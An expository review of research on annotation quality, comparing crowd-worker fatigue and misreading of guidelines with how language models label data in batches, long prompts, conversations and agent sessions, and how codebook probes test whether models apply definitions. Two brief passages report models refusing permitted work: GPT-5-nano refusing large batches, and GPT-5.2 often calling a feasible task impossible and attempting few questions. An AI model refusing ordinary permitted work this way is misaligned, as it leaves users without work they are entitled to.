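These studies don't establish how long an annotation session should be. Beck and colleagues can't tell whether the trend in their data continues after 50 tweets. The Setswana project recommends having all annotators finish a batch within the same short period and watching for lengthening runs of one label. Limiting hours may still be a good idea for the workers' sake.

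### How large the effect is

Evidence of fatigue among experts in other repetitive jobs is also weaker than people expect. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies on the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to spot rare targets the longer they keep watch, but only four took place in real working conditions. In one, radar operators' performance declined after 30 to 45 minutes, and in another, with 16 operators, it didn't decline.

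The effects found in large datasets are modest. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) used four years of records from seven readers, covering more than 170,000 cases. Readers recalled women for further tests at a rate 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. That is very early for fatigue to set in, and a higher recall rate isn't necessarily better.

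University grading is closer to annotation, and its datasets are far larger. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) uses records from a grading system at a large public university. According to Wang's summary, work graded later received lower grades, harsher comments and less careful grading. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported a resulting gap of 0.6 points out of 100 between students with surnames from A to E and those with surnames from U to Z.

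Crowd-workers who choose their own hours and stay with a simple task lose, on average, about one percentage point of accuracy or none over weeks. Over a batch of 50 items, how often people use a label may change by three to five percentage points, though some of that may be chance, and nobody knows whether accuracy changes too. Among students, the evidence conflicts. In the Setswana project, kappa fell by a third, probably more because of scheduling than tiredness. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), students labelled images over several sessions, and 95% to 96% of their labels were within one class of the reference in every session, although the participants, group sizes and times of day varied.

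There are no good figures on fatigue in workers several hours into a sitting they can't easily leave, which is the case that matters most for the comparison with models. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) simulates annotators whose performance drops by 2% or 4% with fatigue, but those percentages are settings of the simulation, not measurements. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned crowd-workers to work for one hour or four, given each worker a separate order of items, and scored the results against reference labels.

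## Whether language models have an equivalent of fatigue

Researchers cite fatigue as a reason to have a model do the labelling. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of how well coding agents follow written instructions, used a language model to classify the contents of 621 versions of instruction files because the researchers expected manual labelling to cause fatigue and inconsistency. A person still checked a sample. Whether a model avoids fatigue depends on how it is given the items.

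### One item per call

A model's weights don't change when people use it. If a program sends each tweet in its own request, along with the codebook, the model computes its scores from only that text and the weights. In the formula for token probabilities given earlier, **h** is the same whether a tweet is first in the queue or ten-thousandth, so the probabilities of "hate speech" and "not hate speech" are the same too. The label may still vary from run to run, but nothing makes this variation grow during the job.

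A language model's labels can become less accurate over the course of a task if the later tweets are harder or the provider replaces the model halfway through, but neither cause is related to how much work the model has done.

Starting afresh each time also prevents the model from learning as it works. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an agent that keeps research records in order and has no memory of its earlier sessions. It cannot tell from the records alone why it filed a borderline entry as it did, so it may file the next one differently. The paper proposes a short log of decisions and reasons, which the agent reads at the start of each session.

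### What carries over when items share a prompt

A language model generates each token of its response from all the text before it. If a prompt contains the codebook and 50 tweets, the label for the fortieth tweet can therefore depend on the other 49 tweets and the 39 labels already written. If a conversation presents the tweets one by one, the label can depend on the 39 earlier tweets and their labels. In *PromptPack*, Koralewski, Barlier and colleagues (2026) call one form of this "context bleeding", where a prominent word in one advertisement affects the tags a model gives to the neighbouring advertisement.

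Researchers accept the risk because the saving is large. Koralewski and colleagues used tagging instructions of about 8,500 tokens, and resending them with every advertisement accounted for 94% of the input their company paid for.

### From one tweet per prompt to a thousand

In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested how many tweets researchers can put in one prompt. Eight models from four providers labelled 3,962 English-language tweets about content moderation. The reference labels came from two trained research assistants, who had already coded the tweets and settled their disagreements. Each prompt contained 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 tweets and asked one of four questions: whether a tweet was relevant, whether it treated moderation as a problem or a solution, what stance it took on Section 230 (the US law that shields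 platforms from liability for users' posts), or which of six topics it covered.

Six of the eight models stayed within two percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy in batches of up to 100 tweets, at less than a fifth of the cost. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even in batches of 1,000, where the Google and Alibaba models lost three or four. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points at batch sizes of 250 and above, and the program that extracts the labels couldn't read many of their responses. For the other six models, it never failed to read more than 1.5% of responses.

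Those two models were also the only ones that Pipal and colleagues could not run at temperature zero or with reasoning switched off, so both models generated hidden reasoning before each answer. GPT-5-nano sometimes refused large batches until the researchers added an instruction to prevent it. At least part of the collapse was therefore a failure to return a usable list, which is weak evidence of how well the models judged individual tweets. Tired crowd-workers make more mistakes, but they rarely return unusable answers.

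On the topic question, several models were more accurate in larger batches, possibly because seeing many tweets together helped them place the boundaries between topics. This result is tentative. Only 611 tweets had topic labels, so the "batch of 1,000" was a single call with 611 tweets, and the researchers ran each condition once, with one shuffled order. On relevance, the question with the most data, most models lost five to nine points at the largest batch size.

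The published averages also don't show where in a batch the errors fell. Errors concentrated in the last tweets of a batch can produce the same average as errors spread evenly, but only the first pattern looks like fatigue.

### Many questions about each tweet

Pipal and colleagues also varied the number of coding schemes in a prompt, meaning the separate questions the model had to answer about each tweet. With 25 tweets per prompt, they asked 4, 10 or 25 questions at once. They added the extra questions, such as whether a tweet was sarcastic, only to increase the work, and they did not score the answers to them. Going from one question to 25 lowered the scores of seven of the models by 1.6 to 6.1 points and that of GPT-5-nano by 15.5. With ten questions, no model except GPT-5-nano lost more than 2.2 points.

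More questions make a longer prompt, so the researchers tested the effect of length separately. Their control prompt was as long as the 25-question prompt, about 5,700 tokens before the tweets, but it asked only the four scored questions and filled the remaining space with background on the history of content moderation. Every model did about as well with it as with the ordinary four-question prompt, so the worse performance came from the number of coding schemes rather than the length of the prompt.

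However, the control matched only the length of the input. Answering 25 questions about 25 tweets requires 625 labels in one response, against 100 in the control, so the models may have struggled with the number of definitions or the length of the response. Neither is much like fatigue, which builds up over a task, because a worker with 25 questions to answer about every tweet is overloaded from the first tweet.

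### Where batches start to fail

Other studies found that accuracy fell at different batch sizes. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of US congressional bills into 21 policy topics. In more than half of the prompt designs, sending one title at a time was not the most accurate option. In batches of 1,000 titles, accuracy dropped markedly, especially for GPT-4o. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), the accuracy of three Qwen3 models held steady at first and then fell sharply as batches grew towards 64 questions. One of them, Qwen3-4B, began to return repetitive or malformed text in batches of more than 50.

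A model's labels can change even when its score stays steady. Koralewski and colleagues tagged 10,000 advertisement titles and judged the tags by how well they predicted clicks. GPT-4.1-nano's tags predicted clicks almost equally well whether the model saw one title at a time or 20, but it used 156 different tags in the first case and 249 in the second.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models on prompts containing up to 2,000 items. Each prompt asked for a total, such as how many film reviews were positive. Every model had classified each item correctly when given it alone. Success rates fell slightly up to somewhere between 20 and 100 items, then collapsed. With 1,000 items or more, no model got the total right more than 40% of the time.

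Some of that collapse comes from the scoring, because one wrong label in a thousand can spoil a total. Suppose a model labels each item correctly with probability 0.999, and its errors are independent. Its chance of labelling all *n* items correctly is

$$0.999^n$$

which is 90% for 100 items, 37% for 1,000 and 14% for 2,000. Totals would collapse even though accuracy per item never changed. This can't be the whole explanation, though. When Chen and colleagues had the cheaper and open models write out a label for every item, the runs that contained mistakes had on average between 5.5 and 117 of them, depending on the model. A steady error rate of 0.1% would give one or two.

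The number of items mattered more than the amount of text. Adding irrelevant sentences lengthened the average item from 136 to 326 tokens but barely changed success rates. Shuffling the items also made little difference.

If models got worse at labelling as a prompt grew, giving them the correct labels should help most in long prompts. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Oolong*, using questions that require a model to classify many short texts and then count or compare them. Most models scored below 50% when the texts totalled 128,000 tokens. Printing the correct label beside each text raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs. Most of the difficulty was in finding and counting the texts. A researcher can avoid this by asking for one label per item and doing the arithmetic with a program.

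Models also failed by not answering. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing for 64% of the questions because it had used up its output allowance on reasoning. GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions, while the newer GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and often responded that the task was impossible. Both models had the same amount of work, so much of the difference must come from how OpenAI built them.

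### Long conversations

In a conversation, a model's earlier verdicts become part of the input for its next one. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals. Each test item came either alone or after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 verdicts, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. In 15.3% of comparisons, the model's most frequent verdict on the item differed with and without this history. Some of those changes would have happened by chance, since the models ran at temperature 1. Verdicts shifted about twice as much on items where the model already gave inconsistent verdicts without the history.

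The average shift was the same after 5 verdicts as after 50, whereas fatigue should deepen as the work goes on. In a follow-up with two models, five lopsided verdicts had the same effect whether they came at the start of a 50-verdict history, came at the end, or were scattered through it. This is less like a decline than like the effect Mathur and colleagues found in crowd-workers, whose previous answer influenced their next.

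The direction of the shift is less certain than its size. Temkit describes a drift towards "no", but under the paper's own formula, the reported averages mean that "yes" became more common after all three kinds of history. A follow-up that measured token probabilities in two models also found "yes" becoming more likely.

### Long agent sessions

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can read files, run commands and act on the results. One session may last hundreds of steps. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the odds that an agent completed its task fell by about a third each time the number of dependent steps doubled, over the range from 2 to 32. Padding the context with extra text lowered success but didn't make the decline steeper. Compressing the context did steepen it, so that the odds halved with each doubling.

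Those steps depended on one another, so an early mistake could spoil the later ones. *CTXAgent* (2026), which presents a system that manages its own context, uses test sessions designed to have such dependencies. It excludes independent questions that a single command could answer, because every system tested got these right. Labelling tweets consists mostly of independent steps, so an agent's performance would probably decline less than the figures for dependent steps suggest.

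### A thousand tweets, three ways

A researcher could have the same model label 1,000 randomly ordered tweets for hate speech in 1,000 separate calls, in one prompt, and in one long agent session. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, but the studies above give a fair idea of what to expect.

When a language model labels each item in a separate call, an item's position in the sequence can't affect accuracy. If the last hundred labels are worse than the first hundred, the reason is chance or a change on the provider's side, even though a graph of the decline would look like fatigue.

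When one prompt contains the whole list, accuracy may be lower overall and lowest near the end, as it might be for a tired worker. But the model receives the whole list before it writes the first label, so the thousandth tweet can affect the first label, whereas a worker's first label can't be affected by work not yet done. Some of the lost accuracy may also be clerical. If the model skips tweet 412 in an unnumbered list, every later label is matched to the wrong tweet. To avoid this, Koralewski and colleagues number each item and have the model copy the number into its answer.

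The agent session comes closest to fatigue. The agent reads a few tweets at a time from a file, so later tweets can't affect earlier labels, while the text of everything it has done builds up in the context. When the context fills up, the software may replace older material with a summary. If the codebook's exception for mockery doesn't survive the summary, the agent will mislabel jokes about prejudice from then on. The researcher would see good labels early, worse ones later, and a recovery in the next session. The errors would still differ from a tired worker's, because they would all be on one kind of tweet. (A capable agent might also write a short program that sends each tweet to a model separately, which turns this case into the first.)

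| | Where accuracy may fall | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in a long sitting | Later items | Sustained work | Rest |
| 1,000 separate calls | Nowhere in particular | None that builds up | None needed |
| One prompt | Any item, perhaps later ones most | Too many items or labels at once | Smaller batches |
| One agent session | Later items | Text that builds up in the context or drops out of it | A new session with the full codebook |

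The remedies differ more than the patterns do. A new call restores a model at once, while a person needs hours of rest or a night's sleep. Leaving a conversation overnight doesn't help a model, because the context holds the same text in the morning and the next label has the same probabilities as the evening before. A rested worker also keeps what they learned the previous day, whereas a new call discards the whole context, including anything that was helping.

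### Whether "fatigue" is a harmless shorthand

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) uses "fatigue" for a decline within a single response, in which the text becomes repetitive and depends less on the instructions. Marwah and colleagues call the term a deliberate analogy and warn against taking it literally. Their "Fatigue Index" combines three measurements: how much weight the model gives to the prompt, how far its internal state has moved since the end of the prompt, and whether it is unusually certain or uncertain about the next token. In a small, 2.7-billion-parameter model, a high index was associated with repetitive text. The responses were at most 120 tokens long, and the index rose steeply within the first five, which is very early for anything resembling tiredness. *Chatsparent* (2026), a demonstration system that also uses the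 term, responds to a high index by changing how the model generates the rest of its answer.

There is a case for using "fatigue" as shorthand, because the word is widely understood and encourages people to check the end of a long run as carefully as the beginning.

The word "fatigue" can mislead researchers. Those who think of a model as tiring will expect a gradual decline, and may limit the number of items per day or pause between batches. In the batch studies, accuracy mostly holds steady and then drops sharply, and in Temkit's conversations the shift was complete within five verdicts. Pauses don't help, and a daily limit has no effect when each item has its own call. Models don't get tired, but a researcher who concludes from this that a model's labels don't depend on how much it receives at once may put 1,000 tweets into a prompt without checking the result.

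"Fatigue" also suggests a feeling. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) put GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 through simulated healthcare jobs in which problems piled up, and asked them to fill in a standard workload questionnaire. The average score rose from 29 to 66 out of 100. Bai and colleagues treat these answers as reports that their prompts elicited, and make no claim about whether the models felt anything. They also made the problems more serious at every stage, so their results can't show whether a long run alone would have raised the scores.

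Saying that "the model gets tired" does little harm in conversation, but it is a poor guide for anyone planning an annotation project, because the remedy depends on the cause. "Accuracy drops in batches of more than 100" is hardly longer, and a researcher can see from it what to change.

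## How crowd-workers misread guidelines

People also expect language models to avoid misreading guidelines, the other fault they associate with crowd-workers. Misreading can happen because a worker didn't read the guidelines, misunderstood them, understood them but preferred a personal standard, or met a case that the guidelines don't settle. Only the first two causes are plainly the worker's error.

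In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had crowd-workers, students, experts and a language model label German restaurant reviews. For each sentence, annotators chose what the reviewer had an opinion about (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and marked the opinion as positive, negative, neutral or conflicting.

Implied opinions count under the guidelines, so "It tasted really good" is a positive opinion of the food. A worker who skipped the guidelines might choose "general" because the sentence doesn't mention food.

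Two of the students misunderstood the guidelines, even though they had both a written version and a video. They labelled every category in every sentence, using "neutral" for categories the reviewer hadn't mentioned instead of leaving them blank. Donhauser and colleagues kept these labels in the dataset because they considered the mistake common and instructive.

The sentence "The pizza was superb and the pasta inedible" should get the label "conflict" for food. A worker may know this and still choose "negative" because they think a kitchen that serves inedible pasta is a bad kitchen.

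The guidelines also left some cases open. Annotators in one version of the task had to mark the words that named the thing under review, and the two experts who set the reference labels found that the rules were too vague about job titles, among other things. An annotator could defend either marking "the waiter" or leaving it unmarked. The experts refined the rules between batches and then revised 48 of the 924 sentences.

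In this last case, the differences between labels are variation rather than error. The worker who disliked the pasta made an error only if the researchers wanted workers to apply a rule rather than give an opinion.

### Skipped and unclear instructions

Checks that researchers build into their tasks give a rough idea of how many people skip or misunderstand instructions. In *HireWatch* (2026), a study of hiring and employment law, people on Prolific chose interview questions from a list. One group of 150 received a company memo on what to assess in candidates, and 120 (80%) could later pick out the areas it named. The other 30 may have skipped the memo, misunderstood it or forgotten it, and some of the 120 may have guessed. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), 7,765 crowd-workers began a training round of five image-labelling tasks, and 6,477 got at least three right, so about one in six failed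 or gave up.

*Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of crowd-workers passed a check meant to be simple and easy to see, although the researchers had filtered the participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. But the texts were long, so many workers may have skimmed them rather than the guidelines.

Workers often say the instructions are unclear. Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017), in *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, surveyed 100 workers on the platform CrowdFlower. About half said that more than 30% of the tasks they had worked on were unclear, and 27% said they completed more than half of the unclear tasks they came across. One in five used a translator for more than half of their tasks. Language may affect the labels too. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that among US residents, non-native English speakers marked significantly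 fewer tweets as hateful, though they may have misunderstood the tweets rather than the definition.

Instructions look better when workers rate individual tasks. Gadiraju and colleagues had workers rate 7,100 Mechanical Turk tasks, which scored an average of 3.77 out of 5 for clarity. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) collected 135 tasks from the same platform, and workers rated their instructions 4.10 out of 5, which was higher than Wu and Quinn had expected. They suspect that requesters (the people who post tasks) leave the platform if they write bad instructions and get bad data, so mostly good ones remain. The raters also saw only screenshots and didn't have to do the tasks. Workers who have misunderstood a rule may well rate it as clear, too.

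Wu and Quinn also tested instructions directly by writing eight versions for one task and giving each version to 15 people. Workers had to extract information from a picture and supply a shortened web address, and many didn't shorten the address. Accuracy was 30 percentage points higher than with the control version when the instructions named the tools to use, and 20 points higher when they included an example. With so few workers, neither difference from the control was statistically significant, but both versions did significantly better than the weakest one. The workers' mistakes therefore depended at least partly on how the instructions were written.

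Nobody seems to have counted how often each of the four causes occurs in a single task.

### Taking the examples for the rule

Guidelines usually include examples, and workers may learn more from these than from the definitions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examines 14 datasets for testing language understanding. Crowd-workers wrote most of this material, typically questions about a text, after reading instructions with about eight examples on average. Parmar and colleagues identified the most common word pattern in each set of examples, then searched for it in what the workers wrote.

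On average, 72.7% of the examples in the instructions shared one pattern, and the same pattern appeared in 60.5% of the collected items. In Quoref, a dataset about which expressions refer to the same thing, 36% of the examples asked for a name with a phrase like "What is the name". Workers used that pattern in 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. In four other datasets, the examples' shared pattern was also more common in the workers' questions than in the examples.

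The task itself may partly explain why workers' questions resemble the examples in their instructions. All three examples for questions about the duration of events began with "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, but "how long" is also the natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked graduate students in language processing to write questions from the instructions with and without the examples. The share of "how long" questions was 68% with examples and 38% without, and the share asking for a name was 32% and 8%. "How long" was thus common even without examples, but the examples nearly doubled its frequency. Only ten people took part, and they were not crowd-workers.

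These workers broke no rule, and they may all have understood the instructions. They inferred a narrower rule from the examples than the requester had in mind, and followed that. The study covers writing, not labelling, so its percentages don't carry over to labels, but the same thing could easily happen in labelling. If every example of hate speech in a codebook contains a slur, some workers will probably look for slurs.

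### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

Whether workers make an error by applying a personal standard depends on what the researcher asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which asks for annotators' own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a view set out in the guidelines. Someone who studies how people perceive hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive annotation. Many datasets don't clearly follow either approach, so a researcher who finds disagreement in them can't tell whether workers broke a rule or gave their own opinion because they thought it was wanted.

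Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two judged whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
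|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa can change merely because a label becomes rarer or more common, but that didn't happen here. The less common label made up between 17% and 21% of the labels in all three groups, as calculated from the two columns. So the detailed guidelines raised agreement about which posts belonged in each category.

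People given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinion, and the two groups disagreed about mostly the same posts. This is probably because a short definition leaves most difficult cases open, so people have to use their own judgement. Crowdsourcing guidelines are usually very short, so many workers who seem to be ignoring the rules in favour of their own standards may have received too few rules to apply.

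The experiment didn't measure accuracy. Detailed guidelines still leave some room for personal judgement. Röttger and colleagues point out that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech are open to interpretation.

### The same words on a different screen

Labels can also change when the rule and the tweets stay the same. In *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), Eckman, Beck and colleagues had 1,007 people on Prolific each label 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The task came in three layouts, each with and without a "don't know" option. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports that these workers marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first, and 39.3% when it came after the question about offensive language.

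A misunderstanding of "hate speech" can't easily explain this gap. Some workers surely misunderstood the term, but there is no reason to expect more of them in one version than in the other, so their mistakes would raise or lower both percentages by about the same amount.

The likely cause is that the layout let workers skip a question. When the hate speech question came first, workers saw the question about offensive language only if they answered "no". When the offensive language question came first, they saw the question about hate speech only if they answered "yes". Workers who wanted to save a click therefore had a reason to answer "yes" to hate speech in the first version and "no" to offensive language in the second.

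The other percentages fit this explanation. In the version that asked about offensive language first, workers marked 33.8% of tweets as offensive. This must mean offensive but not hateful, since workers saw the hate speech question only if they answered "yes" to the first one. Adding the 39.3% marked as hate speech gives 73.1% of tweets with one label or the other. That total was 82.0% when hate speech came first and 81.3% when all three options were on one screen. Tweets with neither label were thus about eight or nine points more common in the version where answering "no" let workers skip the second question.

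Kern and colleagues ran a larger experiment without the shortcut, the one with the 50-tweet sessions described earlier. All 917 workers read the same tutorial, whose definitions and examples they could reopen at any time, and judged every tweet for both labels. The order of the two questions now mattered much less: workers marked 29.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 28.2% when it came second. Kern and colleagues report this difference as significant, but with about 9,000 labels per group it is only two standard errors, even if every label is treated as independent.

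Workers applied the hate speech label 26.8% of the time when both labels were on one screen, and 33.5% of the time when they judged all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language. The single screen may have led some workers to assume, wrongly, that they could tick only one box.

The surrounding tweets can affect labels more than the layout does. In the experiment by Eckman and colleagues, workers marked a set of moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets, and 33% of the time after seeing worse ones.

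Layout effects make misreadings harder to count. If experts set the reference labels in one layout and workers use another, some of the difference between their labels will come from the layouts, and the researcher will record it as the workers' error.

### What tests, training, reasons and revision can repair

Researchers have four common remedies, and each works on different causes.

| | Guidelines skipped | Guidelines misunderstood | Personal standard | Case left open |
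|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension test | Detects it | Detects it if the questions are hard enough | No effect | No effect |
| Training with feedback | Repairs it | Repairs it | May repair it | Only for cases in the training |
| Written reasons | May reveal it | Reveal the wrong rule | Reveal it | Reveal it |
| Revised guidelines | No effect | Repair it if the wording was at fault | Help if they make clear whose view counts | Repair it |

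*HireWatch* tested comprehension with questions about what the guidelines contain, which mainly catch people who didn't read them. Having workers apply the guidelines to items with known answers is a better test of understanding, but only if someone following the wrong rule would get those items wrong. The two students who marked unmentioned categories as neutral would have passed a test made up of sentences that mention all five categories. Neither kind of test changes the mind of someone who knows the rule but disagrees with it, because that person can give the expected answers and then return to their own standard.

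*Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection* describes Crowdaq, a toolkit in which workers read the instructions, practise on multiple-choice questions that come with answers and explanations, and then take a similar test without them.

*Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* (Liu, Soderland and colleagues, 2016) provides the best measurement of what such a procedure can achieve. Workers had to mark whether a sentence stated a person's nationality or where the person was born, lived or died. The guidelines accepted only what the sentence stated. If it said that someone worked in a city, marking the city as their home was an error, even though they probably lived there. A sensible reader who doesn't know this rule will often break it.

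Liu and colleagues first gave workers practice sentences, explained each mistake immediately, and made them correct it before continuing. Workers then answered five test questions, and those who failed most of them had to leave. More hidden questions came later, and workers had to maintain 80% accuracy on the latest ten. To choose these questions, the researchers studied earlier workers' mistakes and picked sentences that people were likely to get wrong if they hadn't understood the criteria.

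An earlier project had collected labels for the same sentences, using hidden control questions and the majority vote of five workers. Its precision, the share of marked relations that were correct, was 0.50, and the new procedure raised it to 0.77. Recall, the share of correct relations that workers found, rose from 0.70 to 0.78. The larger gain in precision would be expected if workers had stopped marking relations that were merely probable. Liu and colleagues scored a sample of 200 against their own labels. They changed the training and the screening together, so some of the improvement may have come from removing workers who misunderstood rather than from teaching them.

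Written reasons help a researcher identify the cause of an error. A worker who writes that every category needs a label has misunderstood the guidelines, while one who writes that bad pasta means a bad kitchen is applying a personal standard. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a more structured approach, in which annotators record the guideline they relied on for each item. If they can't name one, the guidelines probably don't cover that item.

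Reasons can also change labels. In some workflows, people read one another's reasons and may then reconsider their labels. In *Automating Annotation Guideline Improvements using LLMs*, Bibal, Gerlek and colleagues (2025) found in internal tests that people tended to defend their first choice even when it was hard to justify. Beck cites evidence that asking for reasons can improve the labels, but also that experienced crowd-workers were less likely to write reasons when they were optional.

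Only revising the guidelines closes gaps in them. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes a procedure in which workers look for ambiguous cases and the requester labels some of them to use as examples in the guidelines for the main task. This depends on workers who are willing to help. When Bibal and colleagues invited crowd-workers to suggest changes, only two did, with one suggestion each.

Bibal and colleagues also had GPT-4o revise a set of guidelines for marking names of people, places, products and so on in tweets. The original guidelines did not make clear, for example, whether a Twitter handle such as @JohnDoe at the start of a tweet counted as a person. Eight staff members labelled 20 tweets under the old and the new guidelines, and kappa rose only from 0.488 to 0.499.

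The researchers then examined the 39 names and set aside those where the tweet was unclear, where an annotator lacked some knowledge (one took "Real", meaning Real Madrid, for a person) or where someone hadn't paid attention. On the 11 that remained, the new guidelines raised kappa from 0.593 to 0.84. This result favors the new guidelines, because the researchers removed the other sources of disagreement after seeing the labels. Even so, it suggests that better guidelines help a great deal where the guidelines are the problem, which was the case for just over a quarter of the names in this small sample.

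Longer guidelines can also drive workers away. In Wu and Quinn's experiment, the version that explained the criteria for accepting work had 199 words, while the others averaged about 90. The share of viewers who took the task was 45 percentage points lower for the longer version than for the control.

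## How language models misapply guidelines

A language model processes all of the guidelines, however long they are, but the definitions may still have little influence on the label.

Language models learn from their training text how people use words such as "protest", "riot" and "hate speech". A model can therefore choose the right label either by applying the definition in the prompt or by relying on what it already associates with the label's name. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these the model did, because both give the same label on most items.

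### A codebook that excludes strikes

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four codebooks that researchers use to record protests. ACLED, a widely used dataset on violence and protest, requires at least three people demonstrating in person without violence, and it excludes strikes unless a demonstration accompanies them. The ACE program's codebook requires "a large number of people" and counts both strikes and riots. A model that labels by the usual meaning of "protest" will therefore mislabel strikes without demonstrations under at least one of these two codebooks.

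Suppose a researcher applies the ACLED rule to 1,000 news articles. Of these, 300 report marches or rallies, 50 report strikes without any demonstration, and 650 report neither. Model A applies the definition but slips occasionally, missing 25 of the protests and marking 25 other articles as protests. Model B makes no slips, but it counts every strike as a protest. Both models label 950 articles correctly, an accuracy of 95%.

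Model A's errors cancel out, so its total is the correct 300. Model B counts 350 protests, and the extra 50 are all strikes. In a month with many strikes, a graph of its labels would show a wave of protests that never happened. If the articles had included no strikes, model B would have scored 100%, and nobody could have told from its labels that it wasn't using the definition.

The researcher could check the strikes separately, but only after noticing that this definition treats strikes differently from common usage. In a codebook with dozens of categories, such differences are hard to list in advance. Alternatively, the researcher can deliberately change the codebook and see whether the labels change as they should.

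### The probes

Halterman and Keith (2024) introduced seven tests of this kind in *Codebook LLMs* and tried them on four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They used the codebook of BFRS, a dataset that sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories. Later studies have reused the tests.

The simplest test checks whether a model returns only legal labels, meaning those in the codebook. A model fails if it returns "industrial action" when the codebook has no such category. Two more tests check recall. In one, the researcher gives the model a definition copied word for word from the codebook and asks which label it belongs to. The other does the same with the codebook's examples. To pass, the model only has to match identical text.

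In the next test, the researcher reverses or shuffles the order of the categories. This doesn't change the content of the codebook, so every label should stay the same. None of these four tests needs reference labels, so a researcher can run them before paying anyone to label data.

The other three tests do need them. One adds a note to a category's entry saying that the category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and adds a remark about elephants to the document. The researcher runs the model with both additions, with each alone, and with neither. The label should change only when both are present, and the model has to get all four cases right to pass. Another test replaces the label names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1" but keeps the definitions. The last one swaps the definitions between labels, so that "riot" might now have the definition of an assassination. The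 correct answer is then the label whose new definition fits the text.

Three of the four models did well on the tests of legal labels and recall. The fourth did so badly that Halterman and Keith dropped it. All four changed some labels when the order of the categories changed. The two models that went on to the later tests did poorly on the elephant test, and did worse when the category names were replaced with neutral ones or swapped. These models could find a definition in the prompt when asked, but they didn't reliably apply it.

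Halterman and Keith also read a sample of Mistral-7B's responses by hand. The model had labelled a sentence supporting more education funding as "welfare", although the codebook's entry for welfare excludes education. It also chose "rally" for an article with the word "rally" in its first sentence, although the event fitted the definition of "demonstration".

The tests with altered label names are hard to interpret. A neutral name removes useful information as well as misleading information, and a person who had to look up what "LABEL_7" meant for every article would probably make more mistakes too. Swapping names adds another problem, because a person whose codebook defined "aid" as a threat of force might reasonably assume a misprint.

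### Better scores, unstable labels

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) used these tests on a task with much finer distinctions. A model reads a news sentence in which two parties are marked and chooses one of 15 labels for what the first did to the second. If an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the label is "threaten". If the activist carries it out, the label is "protest", and if the activist ends it after negotiations, the label is "yield". All three cases involve a hunger strike, so a model can't get them right from the subject matter alone.

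Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters labelled 1,033 sentences. He and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Definitions helped the models most when the label names alone did not make the boundaries between categories clear. Performance was measured by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. With only the label names in the prompt, the models averaged 0.457. Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and a fuller codebook with examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. When the only question was whether the parties were cooperating or in conflict, the models scored 0.893 with the names alone, and the fuller codebook added only 0.02.

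On a subset of 312 sentences, He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the fuller codebook, and 21.2% of the labels changed. Accuracy barely moved, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because the new errors and new correct labels nearly cancelled out, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed the effect.

With neutral names, the models had F1 scores, weighted by how common each category is, of 0.519 using the fuller codebook and 0.566 using the short definitions. The drop from the accuracy of about 0.61 under the original names looks moderate, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Models given labelled examples but no definitions scored only 0.152, so the models did use the definitions when the names were uninformative.

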